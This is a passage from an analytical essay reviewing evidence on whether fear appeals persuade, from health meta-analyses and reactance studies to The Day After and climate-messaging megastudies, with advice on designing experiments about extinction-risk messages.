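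Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that didn't. This supports a weak version of Witte's claim, that fear appeals work better with a remedy, but counts against a strong version, that they do harm without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found no support for Janis's theory, since high fear did about as well as moderate fear. However, only 21 samples allowed that comparison, and the estimate could not rule out a modest difference in either direction.

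Many individual messages could fail even with an average effect of 0.29, and the results varied far more than chance would explain. In a large anti-smoking study by Wong and Cappella (2009), the frightening message had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when efficacy was high (0.81). In a much smaller study by Ordoñana and colleagues (2009), a frightening message about tetanus worked about as well without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52). This may be because most people already believe tetanus vaccines work and know how to get one.

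Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much more cautious. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. Only six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). When efficacy was low, the estimated effect of threat was negative, though not quite statistically significant. They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy.

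The two teams reached different conclusions largely because they included different studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked whether more frightening messages work better on average, so they could use any experiment that compared more fear with less. Peters and colleagues asked whether the effect of threat *depends* on efficacy, so they could use only experiments that varied both. In the larger analysis, messages with efficacy statements may also have differed from the others in topic or quality, a problem that the stricter rule avoids by requiring random assignment to all four groups. However, the stricter analysis rests on six studies, and one or two new ones could change its conclusion.

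They also counted different outcomes. Attitudes and intentions are easier to shift than behaviour, and most studies in this field measure intentions but not behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies it covered measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

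A third difference, between what a message says about efficacy and what its readers already believe, helps to reconcile the two findings. People who read about gum disease or HIV already know about floss and condoms, so most of them will think of the remedy even if the message omits it. Tannenbaum and colleagues could therefore find that fear appeals without efficacy statements still work, even if Peters and colleagues are right that fear appeals don't work on people who think nothing can be done.

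### Which kind of efficacy matters

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, examined whether frightening messages need to assure people both that the recommended action works and that they can carry it out. They analysed 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, excluding attitudes, with 19,736 participants. The average effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 for messages that assured people the action works and 0.18 for messages without this information. Assuring people that they could carry out the action made almost no difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without).

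This result is weaker evidence against self-efficacy than it appears. Only one paper in the collection had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so the analysis mostly compares messages that also differed in other ways. The analysis is also not independent of the earlier work, because Bigsby and Albarracín began with the same list of studies and added only 15 new comparisons. But when they looked separately at the experiments that had varied both threat and efficacy, adding efficacy information to a frightening message raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found.

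A few experimenters told participants that the recommended action doesn't work well, for example that condoms sometimes fail to prevent infection. On average these messages still had a small positive effect (0.23), although on Witte's account they should have backfired. Bigsby and Albarracín treat the figure with caution because it rests on only 17 comparisons. Such studies are rare, probably because researchers think it unethical to undermine people's confidence in something that protects them. The result is mildly encouraging for writers who want to be honest about a remedy's limits.

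### Resistance to being pushed

A message can also fail because of how its advice is worded. Phrases such as "you must" and "there is no excuse" tend to provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to take away their freedom to choose. They get angry and start thinking of objections.

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025; *Human Communication Research*, January 2026 issue) combined 33 studies. Forceful language increased reactance, with an average correlation of 0.20. Angrier participants were less persuaded (−0.23), as were those who thought of more objections (−0.18). In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same pattern, though results varied widely between studies.

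These effects are modest. Multiplying the 0.21 correlation between forceful language and anger by the −0.23 for anger and persuasion gives about −0.05, a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses by making people angry. This estimate assumes that the anger causes the resistance, but some participants may have been angry because they already disagreed with the advice.

Describing what people stand to lose, instead of what they stand to gain, made no difference to reactance (−0.02). This suggests that people object to being told what to do but don't much mind hearing bad news. If so, the instruction to be afraid in Thunberg's Davos speech would be more likely to provoke reactance than the image of the burning house. Pictures may also trigger it. *When Visual Communication Backfires* reports two experiments with pro-environmental appeals in which features of the pictures,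 such as an angry face instead of a happy one, were associated with a greater sense of threatened freedom.

Tom's story contains no orders, so there is no obvious reason for it to provoke reactance. It might if it ended "You must write to your representative tonight, or his death is on your hands", or if readers felt the writer had invented a dying child to bypass their judgement, although the experiments on forceful wording don't test the second possibility.

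### Reminders of death

Some psychologists expect extinction to be an especially hard subject for fear appeals because it involves everybody's death, including the reader's. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people manage their fear of death by valuing themselves and by belonging to something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. When something reminds people of death, they first push the thought away, for example by finding fault with the information. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend their self-esteem and their view of the world more strongly.

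If the theory is right, the thought of extinction should provoke unusually strong defences, since extinction would also destroy the nations, religions and families that people count on to survive them. The weight this inference deserves depends on how well the theory has done in tests.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the prediction that health messages mentioning death work better when following the advice raises people's self-esteem, as dieting may, and worse when it lowers it, as giving up a suntan may. The estimates were in the predicted direction. Messages that asked people to give up a source of self-esteem had an average effect of −0.11 if they mentioned death and 0.48 if they didn't. But both figures were very imprecise, the second came from only six samples, and Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data did not support the prediction.

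In the best-known experiment on terror management theory, Greenberg and colleagues (1994) had American students write about either their own death or watching television, then rate the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Students who had written about death favoured the patriotic writer more strongly. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that used a procedure designed with advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory disputed which laboratories the analysis should have included.

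*Many Labs 4* tested whether thinking about death makes people more patriotic, not whether it makes them dismiss warnings. Some people may well avoid the subject of extinction because it upsets them, and one can believe that without accepting all of terror management theory. But the theory is now a weak basis for predicting that they will, or for claiming that fear of death keeps the public from accepting warnings about AI.

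### From smoking to extinction

About four in five of the studies in both large meta-analyses concerned health. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals on other topics did about as well as health messages, and the 13 samples on environmental and social issues had an average effect of 0.24. Bigsby and Albarracín excluded attitudes as an outcome and found an effect of only 0.06 for such issues, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The 0.06 figure is more worrying for anyone who wants readers to act, though it comes from only 11 comparisons.

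There is good reason to expect a difference, because in the standard health study the person in danger can also remove the danger. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do. Almost no reader of the virus report sells synthetic DNA, so even a reader convinced that screening would halve the risk usually can't screen orders. For that reader, response efficacy could mean the efficacy of the policy, which might work very well, or of a letter to a politician, which will almost certainly change nothing.

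The letter can be worth writing even if that low opinion of it is accurate. Suppose it had a one in a million chance of bringing about the screening rule. The rule would prevent 40 million deaths in expectation, so the letter would prevent 40. Someone who reasons this way has grounds to write it. But Witte's model is about people's confidence that they can deal with the danger, and a one in a million chance won't give them much.

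Leaving out the remedy probably matters more in a message about extinction than in one about flossing, because readers of a health leaflet can work out what to do from experience. Most readers have no experience of preventing an extinction and may assume that nothing they do would help. They are closer to the low-efficacy groups in the six studies that Peters and colleagues analysed than to the typical participant in the larger meta-analyses.

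The threat itself is also poorly suited to frightening messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found larger effects for messages that stressed both how bad the outcome was and how likely it was to happen to the audience (0.39) than for messages that stressed only how bad it was (0.23). Messages that stressed only severity had no clear effect on behaviour. A writer who reports the panel's 1% honestly can stress that the threat is very severe, but not that it is very likely.

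Other findings are more hopeful. Fear appeals worked better when they asked for a single action than when they asked for a lasting change of habits (0.43 against 0.21), and signing a petition is a single action. Many campaigns also need only public support. A reader can favour compulsory screening without giving anything up, so they have less reason than a smoker to deny the danger.

Hardly any of the studies compared a danger to the individual with a danger to a larger group. Powell (1965) tested messages about a threat to the listener, the listener's family and the nation, and found effects of −0.52, 0.84 and 0.01 respectively. Each comparison involved fewer than thirty men, so these figures are only weak support for appealing to parents, as Yudkowsky did when he warned policymakers about their own children. The result for the nation is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

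### The virus report with and without a remedy

Suppose that we write a copy of each version of the virus report without the sentence that recommends screening, and that we add to the originals something the reader can do, such as signing a petition for a screening law that the government has promised to consider if enough people sign. Witte's model predicts roughly this:

| | With the remedy and the petition | With no remedy |
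|---|---|---|
| Dry version | Many readers think a 1% risk too remote to bother with, and a few sign | Readers lose interest |
| Family version | Frightened readers see a way to help, and more of them sign | Frightened readers doubt the panel, or stop reading and think about something else |

The petition is important to the prediction because the original sentence asks only the suppliers to act. That sentence supplies response efficacy by saying that screening works, but a reader who believes it may still feel helpless. Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that the sentence might be enough by itself, but in their studies the effective action was generally one that participants could take themselves.

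The prediction about the family version with no remedy is the least certain of the four. If messages about extinction work like those on the average topic in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, the story would still persuade people a little. The six studies in Peters and colleagues' analysis suggest that it would have no effect or make matters worse. Those six also dealt with behaviour that individuals could change, so neither analysis settles the question.

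Denial would also affect what readers believe about the risk. The story might lead one reader to raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, because the outbreak is now easy to imagine, and another to lower theirs from 1% to 0.1%, because they can't bear to think it might happen. If an experimenter reported only the average estimate, the two changes could partly cancel out, and the story would seem less influential than it was.

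## How experiments separate emotion from content

If readers of Tom's story estimated the risk as higher than readers of the dry version did, fear would be only one possible reason. Tom's story includes a child, puts the panel's findings at the end, and is 115 words long, compared with 70 for the dry version. It also says that everyone is dead by autumn, while the dry version gives no date.

### The virus report as an experiment

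An experimenter could remove most of these differences by ending every text about the virus with the same dry report, now including the date, and varying only what comes before it. Four groups would read texts of equal length:

| Group | Opening | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The history of lighthouses | More about lighthouses |
| Dry | How the panel arranged its meetings | The dry report |
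| Calm family | Tom's birthday, on which nobody falls ill | The dry report |
| Frightening family | Tom's birthday and the deaths that follow | The dry report |

Comparing the dry group with the control group shows the effect of the facts. Comparing the calm family group with the dry group shows the effect of adding a story about a child, and comparing the two family groups shows the effect of adding the frightening part.

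A computer would randomly assign each participant to one of the four groups, so anxious people are about equally likely to end up in each. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of researchers, explains that differences between the groups' answers then reflect the texts plus some random noise.

Experiments on emotional appeals need a control group that sees no appeal, as *Public Appeals and Collective Crisis Mitigation* (Haan, Heursen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers wrote two equivalent appeals to help reduce the harm from a crisis, one positive in tone and one negative. Both raised contributions by about 20% compared with no appeal. Without the control group, they would have seen only that the two tones had similar effects, and might have concluded that appeals don't work.

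After reading, participants would answer four kinds of question:

- How likely is it that an engineered virus will cause human extinction this century?
- How much worse would that be than a pandemic that killed 80% of people?
- Should the law require suppliers to screen DNA orders?
- Will they sign a real petition for such a law, there and then?

Many participants will repeat the panel's 1% when asked for a probability, so the experimenter should look at the whole distribution of answers, not just the average.

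The experimenter also has to check that the frightening version frightened people. Asking about fear before the other questions might change the later answers, and asking afterwards gives the fear time to fade. To avoid both problems, the experimenter can have a separate sample read the texts and report only their feelings. They should report sadness and anger as well as fear, because if a story arouses all three, the experimenter can't tell which one affected readers' judgements.

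### Texts that differ in more than feeling

Even this design has only one frightening story. If that story increases support for screening, the cause might be fear, but the story might also be better written than the calm one, or parents might have identified with Tom's mother. Recruiting more participants wouldn't help, since they would all read the same two stories. An experiment that compares fearful and hopeful articles about AI has the same problem.

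Using many texts helps separate emotion from content. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to make arguments more or less emotional while keeping their meaning. Most of the changes did not affect how convincing people found the arguments. When they did, more emotion helped more often than it hurt, particularly in political debates. This is useful evidence about wording, but a reworded argument probably arouses much less feeling than the death of a child. *Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* reports a much larger test, of 17 climate messages on 31,324 American adults. With that many messages, researchers can check whether those that arouse more of a given emotion also change behaviour more, although the messages still differ in other ways.

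An emotional text can also convey information the experimenter didn't intend. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, pointed out that people who read about one feature of a situation also change their beliefs about its other features. For example, calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. Readers of Tom's story might infer that the virus is especially dangerous to children or, because his mother is nursing him at home, that the hospitals have closed. The experimenter can test for this by asking readers about both.

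In some experiments, the texts clearly differ in information as well as tone. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which 200 people read about bees and climate change. In the optimistic ending, young beekeepers were learning about the problem and taking action. In the pessimistic ending, bees were dying "at an alarming rate". Anyone who became more worried after the pessimistic ending may have been responding to the news about the bees rather than to the tone.

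### Music and pictures with the words held fixed

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, largely avoided these problems by keeping the words the same. In the summer of 1998, 286 adults in Massachusetts watched a local news programme into which he had inserted an advertisement for one of the two Democratic candidates in the upcoming primary election for governor. Participants thought the study was about what people learn from television news.

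In the fear experiment, the narrator warned that young people were in danger. Some participants heard this over plain pictures of local communities and government buildings, with no music. Others heard the same words over tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use. A separate enthusiasm experiment used a cheerful script, with either the plain pictures or colourful pictures of children and uplifting music. Brader wrote scripts about crime and education, with a version of each script for each candidate.

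The table gives the percentage-point change when he added emotional music and pictures to the same script. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Fear | Enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the candidate in the advertisement | +26 | −10* |
| Kept their earlier preference | −8* | +16 |
| Definitely intended to vote | +8* | +29 |
| Remembered a later news item on schools | +21 | −13* |

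Frightening music and pictures in campaign advertisements persuaded viewers, while uplifting ones made them more eager to vote and more attached to the candidate they already preferred. Brader argued that this difference is evidence against the simpler explanation that music and pictures just make an advertisement more interesting.

Fear also seemed to change how people chose. With the plain pictures, earlier preferences accounted for 21% of the estimated influence on a participant's choice, and opinions of the candidates' character and handling of the issues accounted for 46%. With the frightening pictures, the shares were 2% and 75%. Brader concluded that fear makes people set habit aside and reconsider, which would be evidence against the view that fear only bypasses judgement. But some participants may have switched candidates first and then adjusted their opinions to match.

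The evidence that the advertisement frightened people is weaker than it looks. The average anxiety rating was 1.00 with the frightening music and pictures and 0.56 without, but the reported p-value, under 0.03, comes from a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The pictures may also have conveyed information, since a viewer who sees people taking drugs may conclude that drug use is common. The fear experiment also had only 118 participants, so the 26-point difference is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 10 to 42 points.

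An experimenter could copy this method by playing a recording of the dry virus report with or without ominous music. That would separate emotion from content more cleanly than Tom's story does, but it would test the effect of music, and writers who want readers to fear extinction mostly use words.

### Guesses, promises and time

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson tested this in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*. They repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a randomly chosen group what the researchers were looking for. This didn't change the results, which is reassuring for online surveys, though a cover story like Brader's is still a sensible precaution.

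Stated intentions are a more serious problem, because people can easily say they would sign a petition and then not sign it. It's better to give participants a petition to sign, or let them donate part of their payment. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Can a Song Help People Prepare for a Hurricane?* describes a trial with 974 people from 11 Caribbean countries that measured intentions and immediate actions separately. Participants saw a music video about preparing for disasters, a conventional written message or an unrelated control message. The trial can show whether the video works, but not whether emotion is the reason, because the video also featured artists whom many viewers already knew and trusted.

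Most experimenters measure outcomes within minutes. Brader warned that bursts of motivation are likely to fade unless something renews them. The effects of information may last longer. In *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) drew on 20 survey experiments and concluded that information has small but lasting effects on political opinions. So the facts in the virus report could have a lasting effect even if the extra effect of Tom's death disappeared within a week. To find out, the experimenter would have to question the same people again a month later.

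Participants in an experiment also read what they are given, whereas most people would never come across the virus report. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. Information changed knowledge and attitudes in the surveys, but the announcements had a detectable effect only among people who had been exposed to them.

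### Whether fear was the cause

Suppose the frightening family version raises both fear and estimates of the risk. Many researchers would then use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in risk estimates came through fear. In its simplest form, the analysis multiplies how much the text raised fear by how much higher the risk estimates are, within each group, for each extra point of fear.

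For example, suppose the text raises fear by one point on a seven-point scale, and within each group an extra point of fear goes with an estimate two percentage points higher. The analysis attributes 1 × 2 = 2 percentage points to fear. But the experimenter randomized only the texts. Anxious people may both frighten more easily and expect more disasters. If that fully explained the link between fear and estimates, the true effect of fear would be zero, but the analysis would still attribute two points to it. Readers could also have become afraid because they had decided that the risk was high.

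Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that even experiments cannot overcome some of the threats to this kind of inference. Researchers could improve the design by varying fear separately, for instance by showing some participants a frightening film about something else before everyone reads the same report. If the film raised those participants' risk estimates, that would be more direct evidence that fear affects such estimates, though a film may also arouse disgust or remind people of disasters.

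### How many readers are needed

The average effect of fear appeals in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis was 0.29 standard deviations. The difference between two texts with identical facts may well be smaller, so suppose it is 0.2. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from requiring a two-sided p-value below 0.05, and the 0.84 from wanting 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With d = 0.2, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392. Each group therefore needs about 390 people, and the four groups together need nearly 1,600.

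Small experiments often miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 59 people in each of two groups, an experiment has only about a 19% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. The observed difference would have to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least 80%. Brader's groups were about this size, which is another reason to suspect that his 26-point estimate is too high.

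### 118 people and a climate scenario

Monasterio Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *Comparing logical and emotional arguments for disaster mitigation*, claim to have directly tested whether emotional arguments are better than rational ones at motivating people to address existential threats. They gave 118 participants a scenario about the dangers of climate change, with arguments designed either to arouse emotion or to appeal to reason. They concluded that emotional arguments were clearly better at making people willing to engage with such threats and act on them.

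Their later paper, *Which message works best?* (Astobiza and Ortega-Lozano, 2026), reports t(117) = 2.34, p = 0.032 for the same comparison with the same number of people. Both papers probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as separate findings.

t is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, and the number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. If the researchers had split 118 people into two groups, there would be 116 degrees of freedom, the number of people minus two. We would expect 117 if all 118 people had responded to both arguments and the test compared each person's two responses.

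If each participant saw both arguments, the experiment shows which of the two people respond to more favourably, not which would do more to change the mind of someone who saw only one. Participants could also easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing. The effect would be small, about 0.22 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two responses (t / √n = 2.34 / √118). With two separate groups of 59, the same t would have meant a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations of individual responses.

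The reported numbers are also inconsistent. With 117 degrees of freedom, a t of 2.34 gives a two-sided p of about 0.021, not 0.032. The result is significant at the 0.05 level either way, but at least one of the figures must be wrong. A second study in the 2026 paper compared social comparisons with financial incentives and found no significant difference, t(117) = −1.24, p = 0.11. This p-value is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.22.

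The sample sizes also seem inconsistent. The researchers recruited 236 people and excluded 36 for incomplete responses or failed attention checks, leaving 200. But two tests with 117 degrees of freedom would need 118 people each, or all 236. Either the tests included people the researchers meant to exclude, or the reported numbers are wrong.

Even with correct figures, this would be weak evidence about arguments on extinction risk. The scenario concerned climate change, a familiar danger that most people already have opinions about, and the outcome measured was willingness to act, not action. The result gives some reason to think people responded somewhat better to these emotional arguments than to these rational ones, but little reason to expect that Tom's story would get more people to sign a petition on DNA screening.

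## Evidence from messages about nuclear war, climate change and other large risks

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby towns. About 100 million people watched. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) says that both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. Conservatives predicted panic. David Gergen, the White House communications director, said the film would leave many people feeling hopeless, and complained that it didn't address how to prevent a nuclear war.

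### What the film changed

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film's effects and four decades of surveys. Americans already expected a nuclear war to be terrible. About 70% rated their own chances of survival as poor, and people in Pittsburgh, on average, put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Yet most people seldom worried about it. Fiske compared them to a friend who had a one in three chance of dying of cancer and went on with her normal life.

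In interviews, people describing a nuclear war talked more about ruined cities than injured people, and mostly in general terms such as "utter destruction". Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about human misery. The film gave a mass audience the kind of concrete picture that Schell had tried to give his readers.

The 1983 television film *The Day After* made viewers more pessimistic about food supplies, medical care, the number of survivors and the chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. They also thought about nuclear war more often, though this faded after several weeks. Some worried more, and the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985) found this especially among less educated viewers.

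Fiske cites more than a dozen papers, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, and none found an effect on people's preferences about nuclear policy. She also reports no change in how likely people thought a nuclear war was. An earlier study of *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a film shown in 1970, had found more anxiety but no change in policy preferences.

Fiske argues that a film like *The Day After* brings an issue to mind, and that people who dwell on an issue feel more strongly whatever they already felt about it. Two families interviewed on television fit this account. Both thought the film argued against nuclear deterrence, but the family that supported a freeze called the film a slap in the face for complacent people, and the other called it propaganda. Support for a mutual freeze was also already at 77%, so the film could not have raised it much.

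The film did more to engage people than to persuade them. People rang an anti-nuclear telephone line and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. Fiske found little sign of political action beyond that.

### Viewers, non-viewers and everyone else

Nobody randomly assigned Americans to watch the film, so researchers had to find other comparisons. Viewers and non-viewers are the obvious groups to compare, but they differed beforehand. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation that found no effect of watching, reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch. If viewers had been keener on political action afterwards, that earlier sense of control could have been the reason.

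Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, partly avoided this problem by surveying people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They found that many of the changes also occurred in people who never saw the film, and suggested that the publicity was partly responsible. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore underestimate the combined effect of the film and its publicity, while attributing every change to the film would overestimate the effect of the film itself.

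Their results are less reassuring than Fiske's about what fear does to people. Respondents came to feel more passive about nuclear war, less eager to survive one and less confident that they could help prevent it. Yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched. Under Witte's model, losing confidence should have made them less willing to act. However, stating an intention takes little effort, and the studies in Fiske's review found that few people acted on theirs.

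Contrary to Fiske's summary, Schofield and Pavelchak also found that estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed. Even if the film briefly affected those estimates, it doesn't seem to have started a lasting rise. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling when the film appeared.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran national telephone surveys on the evening ABC broadcast the film *The Day After*. They interviewed 510 people before the programme and 418 after it. Views of armaments and nuclear war stayed the same, but, surprisingly, President Reagan gained support. This may be partly because Secretary of State George Shultz appeared from his living room immediately after the film to say that nuclear war was unacceptable and that American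 policy had rested on this for decades.

The telephone surveys are good evidence against a large shift in opinion, but not against a small one. If support for a freeze was near 77%, the margin of error on the difference between samples of this size is more than five percentage points. People interviewed before the programme had also already seen weeks of publicity about it, so a before-and-after comparison would miss any effect the publicity had already had.

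### The president's reaction

A popular story holds that the film changed President Reagan's mind about nuclear war. Media Education Foundation's *New doc offers a riveting behind-the-scenes look*, an advertisement for a documentary about the film, quotes a reviewer who says the film directly affected Reagan's "whole attitude" to the possibility of a nuclear holocaust.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed", a passage he later quoted in his memoir. But he concluded in the same entry that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Deterrence was already his policy. Two days after the broadcast, he said publicly that the film contained nothing people didn't already know.

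Overpeck finds that *The Day After* had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on placing new American missiles in Europe, and he wanted faster work on the missile defence programme he had announced in March 1983, eight months before the broadcast. He did come to think that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he had other reasons to worry that autumn. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in early November they nearly mistook a NATO exercise for a first strike. Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film depressed him, but it can't show what he would have done without the film.

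He responded much as the public did in Fiske's review. The film strengthened his wish to avoid a nuclear war, and he thought the way to avoid one was to continue what he was already doing.

### How a climate story should end

Climate researchers can randomly assign people to different messages. The experiment on bees that The Psychologist described was one of three published together in 2020. The researchers compared optimistic endings with pessimistic ones, which still left room for things to improve. The third experiment also included a fatalistic ending, in which it was too late for things to improve.

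| Experiment and outcome | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Fatalistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, article: rated risk (0–7) | 5.20 | 5.66 | – |
| 449 people, video and text: rated risk (0–7) | 5.17 | 5.56 | – |
| 1,115 people: emotional intensity (1–7) | 3.22 | 3.69 | 3.74 |

In the first two experiments, pessimistic endings raised participants' ratings of the risk from global warming by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference was not quite statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.055) but was in the second (p = 0.032). The two versions of the video differed only in their last six seconds, but participants also read a written ending afterwards.

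The third experiment measured how strongly people believed that their own actions influence climate change. The fatalistic ending didn't weaken that belief, contrary to what critics of gloomy messages would expect, and the pessimistic ending didn't strengthen it. With about 370 people in each group, the researchers would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 points on their four-point scale.

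They nevertheless concluded from a mediation analysis that pessimistic endings increase people's belief that their behaviour matters. These endings raised emotional intensity, and people who reported more intensity also believed more strongly that their behaviour matters. But the belief may have caused the intensity, and the groups' average beliefs were much the same.

The link between emotional intensity and rated risk was stronger among conservatives, which the researchers took as a sign that gloomy messages might reach people who are usually unconcerned. This evidence has the same weakness, and a much larger experiment gives some reason to doubt that gloomy messages persuade sceptics.

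### Sharing a message and planting a tree

That experiment was a megastudy, which tests many messages side by side on one large sample. Earlier studies' designs differed so much that their results were hard to compare, as Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) explains. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, by a team of nearly 250 researchers led by Madalina Vlasceanu and Kimberly Doell, tested 11 messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information and participation in a tree-planting scheme.

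One message listed the harms of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. According to the universities' announcement, *Psychology study unearths ways to bolster global climate awareness and climate action* (2024), this message increased sharing the most. Social media users who read it were 12% more likely to be willing to share a climate message. But it reduced participation in the tree-planting scheme, which took more work than sharing, and lowered support for climate policies among people sceptical about climate change.

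Gloomy messaging increased sharing but reduced tree planting, so a campaigner who measured only one of these could misjudge its effect. Part of the difference may reflect how much room each behaviour had to increase or how tedious each task was, since none of the 11 messages increased tree planting. The result shows that willingness to share is a poor stand-in for willingness to work, but not that gloom is uniquely bad at producing effort.

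As in the experiment on bees, people may have been responding to the bad news rather than the tone. The post they offered to share was a fact about eating less meat and dairy, not the gloomy message itself.

Another exercise asked people to write to a member of a future generation, a child they were close to. It raised policy support by 10% in the United States and Brazil and by 7% in Russia, but lowered it slightly in India, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. With 63 countries in the study, some differences of this kind will arise by chance, so the result for a single country, such as Serbia, may not be reliable.

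### Guilt and good company

Vlasceanu and Danielle Goldwert then led a megastudy, this time about collective action, that tested 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. Participants could sign up for newsletters, write to their representatives or donate money. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), the most consistently effective message was that collective action had worked before, could work again and would make people feel good and connected to others. A message designed to make Americans feel guilty about their country's emissions had no significant effect on any of these actions.

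Vlasceanu told the newspaper that she had long assumed "you would need to scare people into action", but that scaring people doesn't work for collective action. The failure of guilt is worth taking seriously because the sample was large. If the groups were about equal in size, each had more than 1,700 people, enough to detect an effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Whether the study shows that fear appeals fail depends on what participants saw. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, the guilt message told participants that "We Americans are historically responsible for a great amount of emissions", showed them graphs and then tested their comprehension. Participants may have taken this more as a lesson than as an accusation. One of the messages closest to a fear appeal described millions of deaths from fossil fuels, but it ended by assuring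 people that they could do something about the problem.

The winning message also combined good feeling with information. It told participants that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many people estimate 60%. It described successful campaigns and explained how letters, donations and marches help. Participants then watched a video of a climate march and recalled or imagined making a friend through activism. A person who signed up for a newsletter afterwards may have been responding to the good feeling, to learning that most people agreed with them, or to the evidence that campaigns work.

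One successful message evoked unpleasant feelings by asking people to rate their disgust at polluted national parks and to reflect on how sinful it would be to lose them. The Stanford Daily reports that the message got Republicans to take financial action, which few climate messages do.

*Emotional Complexity Drives Collective Climate Action* analyses the same experiment and finds that advocacy rose most when a message aroused both negative emotions, such as anger or guilt, and positive ones, such as hope or pride. This is in some tension with the newspaper's headline about positive messaging. People who felt more anger, guilt, sadness, anxiety or hope also took more action, though that is only a correlation.

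In a further experiment with 1,986 Americans, messages that combined emotional material with information about whether action works did best. The researchers assigned the two components separately, so this is stronger evidence than the correlations. The result agrees with research on fear appeals that efficacy is important. It also suggests that classifying messages as either positive or negative leaves out those that are both.

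### What counts as an emotional message

Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch, of the University of Geneva, seem to have reached a different conclusion in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of communication strategies to promote climate action*. They combined 71 studies, with 216,000 participants in total, to compare 15 strategies. Emotional approaches did significantly better than presenting scientific evidence, according to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*.

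The disagreement between the meta-analysis and the American megastudy is mostly about what counts as an emotional appeal. The successful emotional approaches in the meta-analysis included storytelling, images, and messages that inspired wonder at the beauty of nature. Wonder is an emotion, but it is different from the fear that Thunberg asked for at Davos. An average over awe, stories and fear doesn't show how well fear works on its own.

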